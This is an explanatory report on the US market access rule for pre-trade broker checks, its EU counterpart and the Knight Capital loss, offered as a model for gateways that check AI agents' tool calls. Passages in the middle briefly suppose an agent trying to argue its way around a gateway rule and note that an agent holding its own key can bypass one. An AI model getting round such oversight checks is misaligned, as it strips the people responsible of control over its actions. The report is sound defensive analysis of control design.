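# Pre-trade risk checks and the market access rule as a model for AI agent gateways

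## What was naked market access, and why is it compared with AI agents?

The market access rule is a United States regulation that requires stockbrokers to run automated checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, adopted it in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5. The rule outlawed naked access, in which a trading firm sent orders straight to an exchange under a broker's identifier and nobody checked them on the way. Engineers and researchers now see the rule as a possible model for controlling AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that act through software tools with limited human direction. Naked access and AI agents are compared because both involve an automated system that uses someone else's access and acts faster than people can watch it.

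### How an order reaches an exchange

Suppose a hedge fund wants to buy 300 shares at $20 each. It usually cannot send the order to the exchange itself, because only broker-dealers, registered firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, may be members of a US exchange (SEC, 2010). So the fund sends its order to a broker-dealer ("broker" below). A careful broker checks that the fund can pay and that the price and quantity are reasonable, then passes the order to the exchange, where a computer matches it with an offer to sell. A clearinghouse then settles the trade.

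The order carries the broker's market participant identifier, a code that the exchange assigns to each member. While preparing its *Principles for Direct Electronic Access to Markets* (2010), IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found that most exchanges' systems could not identify which customer was using a member's code. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whether or not anyone at the firm saw the order.

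According to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), the firms that belong to a clearinghouse are financially responsible for their customers' trades. If the hedge fund buys more than it can pay for, the broker that clears its trades owes the money. If that broker fails too, the clearinghouse can draw on a pool that all its members pay into. A broker that lends out its identifier therefore puts its own money at risk and, to a small extent, the other members' money too.

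### From traditional brokerage to naked access

In traditional brokerage the customer gives an order to the broker, by telephone for instance, and the broker places it. Under direct market access the customer's computers send the order electronically, and it runs automatically through the broker's systems before it goes on to the exchange. Sponsored access cuts out the broker's systems: the order goes from the customer to the exchange directly, still under the broker's identifier. Many sponsored arrangements kept some automated checks along the route, and the industry called these "filtered". Naked access was sponsored access without the filter. (Futures traders used "direct market access" for what stock traders called naked access, so older documents need some care.)

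Naked access appealed to trading firms because it was fast. When two firms spot the same mispriced share, the one whose order arrives first gets the trade. A firm that has posted its own prices also needs to withdraw them before someone else trades at an outdated price. Sang Lee of Aite Group, a Boston consultancy, gave typical delays in *Land of Sponsored Access*, an article based on a longer Aite report. Ordinary direct market access took 4 to 8 milliseconds. Filtered sponsored access, with the customer's server next to the exchange's, took 550 to 750 microseconds (millionths of a second), and naked access took 250 to 350 microseconds.

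So most of the gain came from bypassing the broker's systems, and much less from dropping the checks. Lee put a typical full set of pre-trade checks at about 125 microseconds, or 5 to 10 microseconds per check. High-frequency traders were competing over delays that small, though they would be trivial for almost anyone else.

Defenders of naked access argued that brokers vetted these customers thoroughly, that the customers ran sophisticated checks of their own, and that monitoring at the exchange plus a copy of each completed trade gave the broker enough information. They also objected, fairly, that filters can wrongly flag strategies that place many orders and cancel most of them, a concern Lee shared. Opponents answered that a copy of a completed trade arrives too late to prevent the trade, and that some of the customers had little capital and doubtful controls.

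A broker that insisted on checks risked losing business to one that did not, because filtered access was slower and cost customers more. Spicer reported in *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading* (Reuters, December 2009) that Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered naked access, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs offered only filtered access. Europe did not allow naked access.

### How common was it?

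The 38 percent in that headline became the standard figure. It comes from the longer Aite report, which Lee (2009) published on December 14, 2009 under the same main title as the article. Aite estimated that naked access made up 9 percent of US stock trading in 2005 and 38 percent in 2009, with all sponsored access, filtered and naked, at half. An SEC commissioner cited the 38 percent when the Commission considered its proposal in January 2010, and the final release also included it, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article.

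The figure was an estimate by one consultancy, Aite, which Spicer reported drew on trading venues, brokers, vendors and trading firms, as well as in-house estimates. A direct count would have been hard because most exchanges could not tell which firm was trading under a broker's code. What the figure measures is also somewhat unclear. Spicer's opening sentence describes trading by firms that have naked access, which could include trades they did not send through it.

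Other figures from the time are lower or vaguer. Lime Brokerage, which argued against naked access and so had no obvious reason to understate it, told the SEC that estimates ran from 10 to 38 percent of trading, and that naked access's share of orders placed was probably much higher. A Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that sponsored access of all kinds might exceed 15 percent of that exchange's volume. Naked access seems to have carried at least a tenth of US stock trading, and possibly more than a third.

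### Speed multiplied by delay

In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2010) worked through an example of what could go wrong. Trading algorithms could by then place more than 1,000 orders a second, a figure that the Commission took from a Lime Brokerage letter. Suppose one malfunctions and repeats an order for 300 shares at $20, and two minutes pass before anyone notices:

- 1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders
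- 120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Each order is worth only $6,000 and would look unremarkable to a person reviewing it. The trouble lies in the rate, which comes to $6 million a second. More generally, if an actor takes *r* actions a second, each putting an amount *v* at risk, and *T* seconds pass before somebody stops it, the total is

*r* × *v* × *T*

and nothing in that product has a ceiling. Better monitoring shortens *T*, but as long as a person has to notice the problem and react, *T* will rarely fall below some seconds and may run to hours.

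If the broker's system instead rejects any order that would take the customer's total exposure (completed trades plus open orders) above a preset limit of $30 million, the faulty algorithm reaches that limit after five seconds and adds no exposure in the remaining 115. The delay in noticing still matters for other reasons, but it no longer determines the size of the damage. IOSCO wrote that "Whatever level of risk a firm accepts, it must never be infinite," and added that in automated trading only automated controls can enforce such a limit.

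The $720 million is the value of the orders entered, not the money lost. Some of the orders would find no seller, and the firm could sell the shares it did buy. If every order were filled and the firm then sold the shares for 5 percent less than it paid, it would lose $36 million, enough to bankrupt a small firm.

Real incidents before the rule fit the pattern, with some variation. In the most extreme one, a US trading firm went bust in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee with no role in algorithmic trading switched on an algorithm. The firm took 47 minutes to realize it had gone bust. The details are somewhat uncertain because the Chicago Fed took the story from remarks by the head of the Eurex exchange at a 2007 conference and did not name the firm.

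In one quarter of 2009, the broker Southwest Securities lost $6.3 million through another broker trading under its sponsorship. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close, so *T* has to include the time it takes to act on a warning. In 2005, a trader at the Japanese brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen. Here the problem was the order's size, not the speed of trading. Even instant detection would have come too late, and only a check on the order itself would have helped.

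### When the rule came

The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010. On May 6, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash." The SEC adopted the rule on November 3 and required compliance by July 14, 2011. Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software on August 1, 2012, more than a year after that deadline.

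The market access rule was already in force when Knight suffered its loss, and the SEC penalized the firm for violating it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this order correctly, but Rashie and Rashi (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, present the rule as a response to failures that include Knight's. The order matters to anyone who wants to copy the rule, because it makes the episode evidence about how such checks can fail rather than an argument for having them.

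### Agents, tool calls and gateways

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, repeating these steps until it reaches a goal or uses up a budget. Today a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually does the reasoning. For this report, an agent differs from a chatbot in that it can change things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only systems that can do most of a task independently, which in practice means they can choose their own tools and have "write access" to a computer.

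A language model produces text, and it acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool and fill in the details for other software to carry out. Under the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting models to tools, the model decides when to call a tool. *Policy Overview*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of a customer service agent handling a refund. The agent outputs a message with the name of the refund tool, the order number 12345 and the amount 450. No money moves until another program acts on that message.

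An agent gateway is software that checks each request an agent makes before the action happens, and can allow, reject or hold it. In Amazon's example, the gateway applies a written rule that this agent may issue refunds of less than $500, so the $450 refund goes through and a $600 one would not. The rule runs outside the agent's own code, so it still applies if the agent forgets it or tries to argue its way around it. Google sells a similar product, which by default blocks any tool that an administrator has not explicitly authorized, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*.

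The arithmetic in the SEC's example also applies to AI agents. Amazon's sample rule applies to one refund at a time. An agent stuck in a loop that issues ten refunds of $450 a second would pay out $540,000 in two minutes, and each refund would satisfy the rule. Having a person approve each request would prevent this, but would also remove most of the reason for using an agent. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

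### The comparison

| | Stock trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automated actor | A customer's trading algorithm | The agent |
| Party that lends it access | The broker, through its identifier | The person or company whose accounts and passwords the agent uses |
| Single action | An order | A tool call |
| Place to check it | The broker's pre-trade checks | The agent gateway |
| Unchecked version | Naked access | An agent connected straight to the service |

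The market access rule already applies directly to AI agents that trade shares through a broker, because it covers every order a broker sends to a US exchange, whatever produced it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists the rule among the controls that conventional algorithmic trading must already follow and recommends similar hard limits for language-model agents. The controls that *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests on trading agents correspond closely to the rule's. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) draws from the rule the general principle that any system with authority to place orders needs limits that apply before the trade.

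Options trading illustrates why the lender of market access is a good place to put the check. Options are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Someone who sells ("writes") an uncovered option, such as the right to buy a share they don't own, can face unlimited losses. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) found that the brokers Robinhood and Alpaca do not let customers write uncovered options. Each broker's restriction applies to every agent on its platform, including future ones, however badly the developer built it. At the other brokers in the study, an agent has the same permissions as its human owner.

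The comparison is weaker outside trading. An order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can add up a customer's exposure in dollars and compare it with a limit. There is no obvious equivalent for an email sent in error or a deleted database. Exchanges also accept orders only from their members, so every order passes through a firm on which a regulator can place a duty. Most online services accept requests from anyone with a valid password or key, so an agent that holds the key itself can bypass a gateway.

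## What does the market access rule require, and how does each check work?

Besides requiring automatic checks on orders, the market access rule makes a broker keep control of those checks itself and review them at least once a year. The text is only about a page long and sets no dollar limits. Most of the detail comes from the release that the SEC published with the rule, and from the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), in which the agency's staff explain how they read it. (The staff's answers are guidance and do not have the force of a rule.)

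### Who has to check, and which orders

Paragraph (a) of the rule defines market access as the ability to trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system, a venue that matches buyers and sellers but isn't registered as an exchange. Paragraph (b) applies the rule's requirements to any broker that has this access or provides it to someone else.

The rule covers nearly everything that such a broker sends to those venues, including shares, options and bonds, whether for customers or for the broker's own account. The SEC made it this broad because a program can malfunction and a person can mistype in any kind of trading. Several commenters had wanted it to cover only naked access, which they saw as the real danger. SEC staff later confirmed that the rule also covers the quotes of market makers, firms that continuously post prices at which they will buy and sell. It does not cover futures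 contracts. Manual checks are enough only when people handle an order by hand from start to finish, as when a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person.

The original proposal would not have covered orders that firms other than brokers send directly to alternative trading systems, which, unlike exchanges, can accept such orders. Nine commenters wrote about this gap, and none defended it. Nasdaq wanted to apply the rule to the non-brokers themselves, while the trading firm GETCO wanted to make them register as brokers. The SEC instead made the trading system's operator run the checks, since the operator was already a registered broker and the orders had to pass through its systems.

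Other commenters worried about delays if every broker had to check an order, since an order may go through two or three brokers on its way to an exchange. The rule therefore applies only to the broker with market access. When an exchange uses a broker to forward orders to another exchange with a better price, that broker is exempt from most of the checks because the orders have just passed them. It must still screen for erroneous and duplicate orders, which its own systems could introduce.

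The SEC estimated that about 1,375 brokers would have to comply and that 95 percent of them would only need to upgrade existing systems. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011), a notice published two weeks before the July deadline, gave brokers more time to meet certain requirements.

### The checks on each order

Paragraph (c) lists the checks without putting them in order. A broker's system could run them as follows, rejecting the order at the first failure:

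1. The sender must be someone whom the broker has approved in advance, and the system must confirm the sender's identity.
2. The customer must be allowed to trade the security, and the order must meet any legal condition that applies before trading. The system would reject an order in a share whose trading an exchange has halted, for example.
3. The size and price must be within set bounds. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Comparing the price with the current market price would catch this.
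4. The order must not look like an accidental repeat of earlier ones.
5. The orders sent over a short period, such as a second, must stay within bounds when taken together.
6. The customer's total exposure, including this order, must stay below a preset threshold.

The broker chooses the limits. Suppose it allows a customer at most $100,000 per order, ten identical orders in any second, $1 million of orders in any second and $30 million of total exposure. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example sends 1,000 orders of $6,000 every second for two minutes. The table shows how much would get through if the broker ran each check alone.

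| Check in use | Value of orders accepted in two minutes |
|---|---|
| None | $720 million |
| Maximum order size | $720 million |
| Ten identical orders a second | $7.2 million |
| $1 million of orders a second | About $120 million |
| $30 million of total exposure | $30 million |

The size check blocks none of these orders, because each is far below the maximum. The duplicate test works best, but only if the orders are identical. If the fault also changed the number of shares slightly each time, the duplicate test would miss the orders, and the customer would reach the $30 million threshold after about 30 seconds even with the one-second limit in place. Even with identical orders, the duplicate test keeps letting some through for as long as the fault lasts, so it would accept $216 million in orders if nobody noticed for an hour.

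In the earlier formula, *r* × *v* × *T*, the size check limits *v*, the value of each action. The duplicate and short-window tests limit how fast the value can build up. Only the total threshold limits the whole product. The other checks are still useful because they can stop a fault long before it reaches the threshold, and because a single order at an absurd price can do harm while staying well below the threshold.

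The duplicate test was the hardest to specify. The New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to drop it or let brokers apply reasonable standards, and a securities industry association feared that the test would reject genuine orders. The SEC kept the test but told brokers to consider each customer's usual trading. It noted that a test for a high-frequency trader might be more tolerant than one for individual investors. This is reasonable, but the customers whose programs can do damage fastest may then face the loosest duplicate test.

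### Rejecting an order or raising an alarm

Brokers' systems can respond to a failed check with a hard block, which rejects the order, or with a soft alert, which warns a person who can let it through. The rule's provisions on thresholds and erroneous orders require a hard block. Soft alerts are a useful addition, and the SEC suggested that brokers might want an early warning when a customer nears its threshold.

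SEC staff rejected two other arrangements that some firms asked about. In "chase and cancel", the broker lets the bad order go to the exchange and immediately sends a cancellation after it. In the other, the broker scrambles the order so that the exchange cannot process it. An order that reaches the exchange might trade before the cancellation arrives, and garbled messages could disrupt the exchange's systems.

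The rule also requires that the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report of each completed trade. These reports help them work out the firm's actual exposure and halt suspicious trading. Searching for fraud and manipulation may take longer, because it often requires looking at a pattern of trades.

### Choosing the threshold

The rule refers to credit thresholds for customers and capital thresholds for the broker's own trading. The SEC expects the broker to research each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, write down its reasons for the limit, and adjust the limit when circumstances change. The broker should also set narrower limits for particular securities or industries where appropriate. Two commenters called this requirement unclear, and Deutsche Bank worried that a regulator could penalize a broker for having too few of these narrower limits. The SEC kept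 the wording and left the decision to the broker.

SEC staff say a broker should be able to show how its chosen threshold "meaningfully limits" its exposure. A threshold the customer could never reach would presumably fail that test. The broker may raise a threshold after it has blocked some orders, if circumstances justify the increase and the broker records why.

The staff considered a customer with a $5 million threshold who trades several kinds of product through the same broker. Only securities orders sent to exchanges or alternative trading systems must count against the threshold. The broker should consider the customer's futures and other trading when it sets the threshold, but those orders need not count against it afterwards. When the customer is itself a broker with many clients, the rule requires one threshold for that broker, not one for each client.

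### Why orders count before they trade

The SEC decided that brokers should measure exposure by orders entered, whether or not they trade. Goldman Sachs had proposed counting only completed trades, with the broker blocking new orders and canceling open ones once those trades exceeded the limit.

Counting only completed trades understates a customer's exposure, because open orders are commitments that anyone in the market can accept. Suppose none of the faulty algorithm's first 10,000 orders has traded yet. The count would be zero, although the customer would have $60 million of open orders. If the price then moved, many of them could trade before the broker could cancel the rest.

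Counting every open order in full greatly exaggerates what some customers are likely to owe, because they place many orders and expect only a few to trade. Commenters warned that full counting would lead these customers to post fewer orders, making the market harder to trade in. As a compromise, the SEC lets a broker discount open orders according to how likely they are to trade, if the broker has a reasonable model and keeps checking its accuracy.

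The rule gives no formula, but a simple version would be

*E* = *C* + *p* × *O*

where *E* is the customer's exposure, *C* is the value at risk from completed trades, *O* is the value of open orders including the new one, and *p* is the share of open orders that the broker expects to trade. The system rejects the new order if *E* would exceed the threshold. Without a discount, *p* is 1.

Suppose the threshold is $1 million and the customer has no completed trades. With no discount, the customer can have $1 million of open orders. If 5 percent of its orders usually trade, the broker might set *p* at 0.05, and the customer could then have $20 million of open orders. The discount makes the limit more practical on an ordinary day but weaker during the malfunctions and crashes it is meant to guard against. A malfunctioning program may place orders at prices that others are eager to accept, and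 in a crash many resting orders can trade at once. The customer could then end up with $20 million of trades against a $1 million threshold. Checking the model regularly, as the SEC requires, would not help much with a failure that has never happened before.

### One limit across several exchanges

A customer may trade on many venues at once, and a separate check at each one covers only part of the customer's trading. If a broker set a $1,000,000 limit at each of five exchanges, the customer could reach a total of $5,000,000.

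One commenter asked whether brokers could set a separate limit for each market. The SEC said they could, so long as the separate limits add up to no more than the overall one. In its example, a broker with a $1,000,000 limit for a customer and access to five venues may set a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise the limit at one venue just because the customer hasn't used its full limit at another. It has to run each check as if the customer had already reached its limit at every other venue.

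This is safe but can block orders that are within the customer's overall limit. A customer with no exposure who wants to buy $300,000 of shares on one exchange would exceed the limit there, even though the purchase is less than a third of its overall limit. The alternative is to check every order against a single counter, which would let the customer use the full $1,000,000 wherever it liked. But then each order has to wait for that check, and the system depends on the counter working. The SEC permits either method.

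### Why brokers and not exchanges

Several large brokers, including Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, suggested that exchanges run some of the checks. Every order must reach an exchange whichever broker sends it, so a check there would treat all customers alike, and no broker could win business by checking less strictly. Exchanges also know their own trading halts and special order types best.

The SEC agreed that exchanges' checks could be useful but made brokers responsible "in the first instance", mainly because brokers were already legally and financially responsible for orders sent under their identifiers. The five-venue example suggests another reason. An exchange sees only the orders it receives, so it cannot calculate a customer's total exposure. It also has no particular knowledge of how much a given hedge fund can afford to lose.

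A broker may use an exchange's checking software to meet its own duties if the broker sets the limits and has confirmed that the software works. Exchanges may also add their own checks. If the broker relies on separate systems at several exchanges, SEC staff expect it to coordinate them.

### Direct and exclusive control

Paragraph (d) requires the checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to watch the checks working in real time, and only they may decide to change them. A customer who wants a higher credit limit midday has to ask the broker.

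The SEC allows the broker to use a system that an independent company designs, hosts and maintains. That company may enter a new limit on the broker's behalf, but only when the broker tells it to in that particular case. The broker may not give it a standing instruction to raise the limit whenever certain conditions arise. The broker must also investigate whether the system works, and may not rely solely on the supplier's assurances, even if the supplier is an exchange.

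The customer is the one party that must take no part in the broker's checks. Before the rule, some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. An association of hedge funds and other investment managers argued that customers' technology could be as effective as brokers', and that slow checks by a broker could give the broker's own traders an advantage over its customers. The SEC accepted that some customers had good technology, but objected that they would in effect be policing themselves. A trading firm that wants to place more orders has a reason to loosen its limits, and the broker would bear much of any resulting loss.

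Lime Brokerage suggested a compromise in which the broker would buy the customer's system and disable the customer's control over it. The SEC's final position rules this out too, because the broker may not rely on technology that the customer designed or built. Nor may it rely on technology from the customer's affiliates or from any supplier whose business ties with the customer could interfere with the risk checks. Customers may still run stricter checks of their own before an order reaches the broker's checks.

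SEC staff said that a broker may put its checks on computers at the customer's premises if it monitors them rigorously to make sure nobody tampers with them. A broker may not hand control of the checks to another company merely because the two have the same owner.

The rule has one exception, for customers that are themselves registered brokers. Suppose a small broker sends its clients' orders through a larger one that has market access. The larger broker may see only the combined trading and know nothing about the individual clients. It can assign the small broker some of the legal checks, such as whether an investment suits a client, which securities a client may not trade, and whether a client is manipulating prices. The SEC requires a written contract and a thorough investigation first. The larger broker must keep reviewing how well the small one does these checks, and remains responsible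 if the small one fails.

The exception does not cover the financial checks. The larger broker must itself control the credit threshold and the tests for erroneous and duplicate orders.

### "Reasonably designed" and the chief executive's signature

The rule requires checks that are "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders. This standard applies to the whole system, and it lets a broker with many small investors choose different settings from one that serves high-frequency traders. A fixed limit in the rule would have been far too high for some customers and too low for others, and would soon have become outdated.

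The drawback is that a broker cannot look up whether its settings are good enough. It decides for itself, and a regulator may disagree later, quite possibly after something has gone wrong. Knight Capital had checks in place when it suffered its loss, and the case against it centered on whether they were reasonably designed.

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review the checks regularly so that they stay effective, and to fix any problems promptly. At least once a year, the broker must also review its market access business under written procedures and keep a record of the results. The chief executive must then certify that the checks comply with the rule and that this review took place. *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists periodic testing of the checks as the basis for this certification.

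Some commenters wanted a chief risk officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or someone of equivalent rank because it wanted the most senior managers to take responsibility and talk to their compliance staff. It estimated that this would take five hours of the chief executive's time a year, at an assumed $4,055 an hour. In that time, a chief executive could question the people who run the checks but could hardly examine the software.

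Paragraph (f) lets the SEC exempt a broker by order if it finds that doing so is in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors.

### The European version

The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), known in the industry as RTS 6. Under both this and the US rule, orders count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them, a firm that gives customers electronic access must put their orders through its own checks, and only that firm may set or change the limits.

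RTS 6 is more specific about the checks. Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and size of orders, as the US rule broadly does, but it also requires a limit on the number of messages, for which the US rule has no separate limit. Every new order, change or cancellation is a message, and too many can slow down an exchange even if hardly any trades result.

Article 15 also requires an "execution throttle", which counts how many times an algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, it switches the trading system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Unlike the duplicate test in the earlier table, the throttle does not reset its count every second. If the firm set the limit at 50 and each order counted as one repetition, the SEC's faulty algorithm would stop after $300,000 of orders.

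Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately. This is a kill switch, a control that stops a system's activity at once. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or customer is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel orders selectively. The text of the US rule does not mention a kill switch.

RTS 6 requires alerts about unexpected trading to appear within five seconds. In that time, the faulty algorithm in the SEC's example could enter $30 million of orders, and a person would still have to read the alert and respond. The regulation therefore treats alerts as an addition to the automatic checks.

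There are other differences:

- RTS 6 applies to trading firms that use algorithms as well as to the firms that give them access. An order may therefore go through two separate sets of checks, whereas the SEC requires only one.
- Before a firm starts using an algorithm, it must limit how many securities the algorithm can trade, how many venues it can use, and the number and value of its orders.
- If a firm wants to submit an order that its checks have blocked, it may do so only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. The SEC's staff ask for appropriate circumstances, supervisory procedures and a record of the reasons.
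- Once a year the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must also write a report on its systems for senior management to approve.

The UK kept Article 15 when it left the EU, and its published text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) still lists the same checks.

More detailed rules have not produced uniform practice. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published non-binding guidance for national supervisors on areas where their approaches had diverged, including pre-trade checks (ESMA, 2026). The guidance also covers the use of AI in trading. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces it to a 2024 review of firms' checks, which followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic stock markets.

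### The futures industry's view

Unlike the market access rule, the FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends that credit limits set by brokers apply after trades take place. The FIA, the futures industry's main trade association, recommends simple checks close to the individual order as the main defence against malfunctions. These include a maximum order size, a maximum distance from the market price, and a maximum position that a trading system can build up in a day.

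The FIA's argument is largely that a single check can't gather everything it would need before each order. A trading firm may use several brokers and systems, and its true exposure depends on all of them, on the positions it held at the start of the day, and on the collateral it has posted. The FIA also points out that credit limits protect the broker from a customer who cannot pay, while order checks protect the market from disruption. A rich customer with a faulty program could cause plenty of disruption without threatening its broker's finances.

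That last point is sound, and the SEC's rule partly reflects it by requiring checks for erroneous orders as well as the threshold. But the difficulty of measuring total exposure is a weaker argument against checking a threshold before each order. The US threshold only requires a broker to add up the orders that pass through its own access, which it can see. The broker doesn't need to know everything about a customer's finances at every moment.

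The FIA's daily position limit is also closer to the SEC's threshold than their wording suggests, because it counts open orders as well as completed trades, and the system can reject an order that would breach it. The FIA calls the limit a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and acknowledges that not every system can use it. Where a firm does use it, the limit caps the position a runaway program can build up through that system, which order-by-order checks alone cannot do.

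The two also differ on who should do the checking. The SEC made brokers primarily responsible, but the FIA wants the trader, the broker and the exchange to run similar checks, with the exchange's checks setting a minimum standard for everyone. It says only the trader should set limits on repeated executions, because the right number depends on the strategy. The FIA, which represents the exchanges, brokers and trading firms that would have to comply, also urges caution about mandatory message limits, since no single limit would suit every strategy. RTS 6 avoids much of this problem by letting each firm set its own limit.

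The FIA regards a kill switch as a last resort, and possibly redundant if all the other checks work. A person has to judge when to use one, and cancelling every order can leave a firm with half-finished trades that it needs to complete. Some kill switches therefore block orders that would add to a firm's risk but allow those that would reduce it. If a broker uses the switch on a customer, the customer should not be able to undo it.

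Two of the FIA's smaller recommendations address ways the checks themselves can fail. A limit on messages should never block a cancellation, because a firm whose program is malfunctioning must be able to withdraw its orders. And if nobody has set a maximum order size for a product, the system should reject all orders in it, so that a forgotten setting blocks trading rather than leaving order size unlimited.

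## Why did the rule not prevent Knight Capital's loss?

Knight Capital had many controls on August 1, 2012, but none could block an order on its way from the firm's malfunctioning software to the exchanges, even though the market access rule required that kind of check. Most public knowledge of what went wrong comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

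Knight was a broker that traded for itself and carried out orders for other brokers' customers. It accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Six weeks before the accident, its chief executive told Congress that the firm had traded more than $24 billion a day in 2011 and that its data centers were among the most reliable in the industry (*Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*, 2012).

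### The eighth server

According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to launch a program on August 1 for small investors' orders, partly to win back business from firms like Knight. The SEC approved it on July 3, four weeks before the launch. Knight changed its software so that its customers could take part.

The changes affected SMARS, the router that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and, where necessary, split them into smaller "child" orders for different venues. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 each. A router like this has to count the shares it has bought or sold so it stops when the parent order is complete.

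SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but Knight did not retest it.

For the new NYSE program, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate the new function instead. Over several days starting on July 27, technicians installed the new code on seven of SMARS's eight servers. One of them missed the eighth, so "yes" still activated Power Peg there. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

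Each of these mistakes would probably have been harmless without the others. If the counter had still worked, for instance, Power Peg would have filled each order once and stopped.

### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

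The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

These positions did not cancel out, because they were in different stocks. Knight's buying had also pushed prices up, and its selling had pushed them down. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. To close its positions, Knight had to sell stocks it had bought at inflated prices and buy back stocks it had sold at prices that were too low. Exchanges can cancel obviously mistaken trades, but City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the NYSE did so in only six of the 140 stocks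 where it found irregular trading.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) later reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million including related costs. The loss nearly equaled the firm's cash at the end of 2011. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million on August 6, and it merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July.

Trading on the NYSE grew heavier for almost half an hour after people first noticed the problem. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the NYSE contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. According to their newspaper's analysis of NYSE trading, volume was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

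### Why the existing controls did nothing

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders inside the firm. These checks all ran before orders reached SMARS. They examined the 212 customer orders, which were valid, but could not examine the millions of child orders that SMARS then created.

Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For a customer order of 1,000 shares, a simple check could have blocked any child order that would take the total above 1,000. Power Peg originally had a counter that did much the same job, but the counter was part of the router's own code, and a change to that code disabled it.

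For some orders, SMARS had a price cap that stopped the router from paying more than 9.5 percent above the best available price when the parent order arrived, or selling for more than 9.5 percent below it. But the cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening and meant to send to the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this kind. Even if the cap had covered them, it might not have helped much, since Knight could build up a huge position in a stock without moving its price by 9.5 percent.

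The unwanted positions collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which Knight used to hold, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, counting long and short positions together. Knight had not connected this limit to any automatic control, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count open orders. The firm had no overall capital threshold that could block orders.

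Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down by themselves when they breached limits on profit and loss, but SMARS had nothing similar.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account on PMON, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after trades had taken place. PMON could not block orders and did not generate alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not display limits either, so staff had to remember the account's $2 million limit to know it had been exceeded. It also lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

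From 8:01, some customers' pre-market orders for the new program caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had received 97 of these emails by 9:30, and nobody acted on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes them as alerts, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff did not generally read them. The emails named the faulty function almost an hour and a half before it did any damage, though they probably looked less useful to staff at the time than they do in hindsight.

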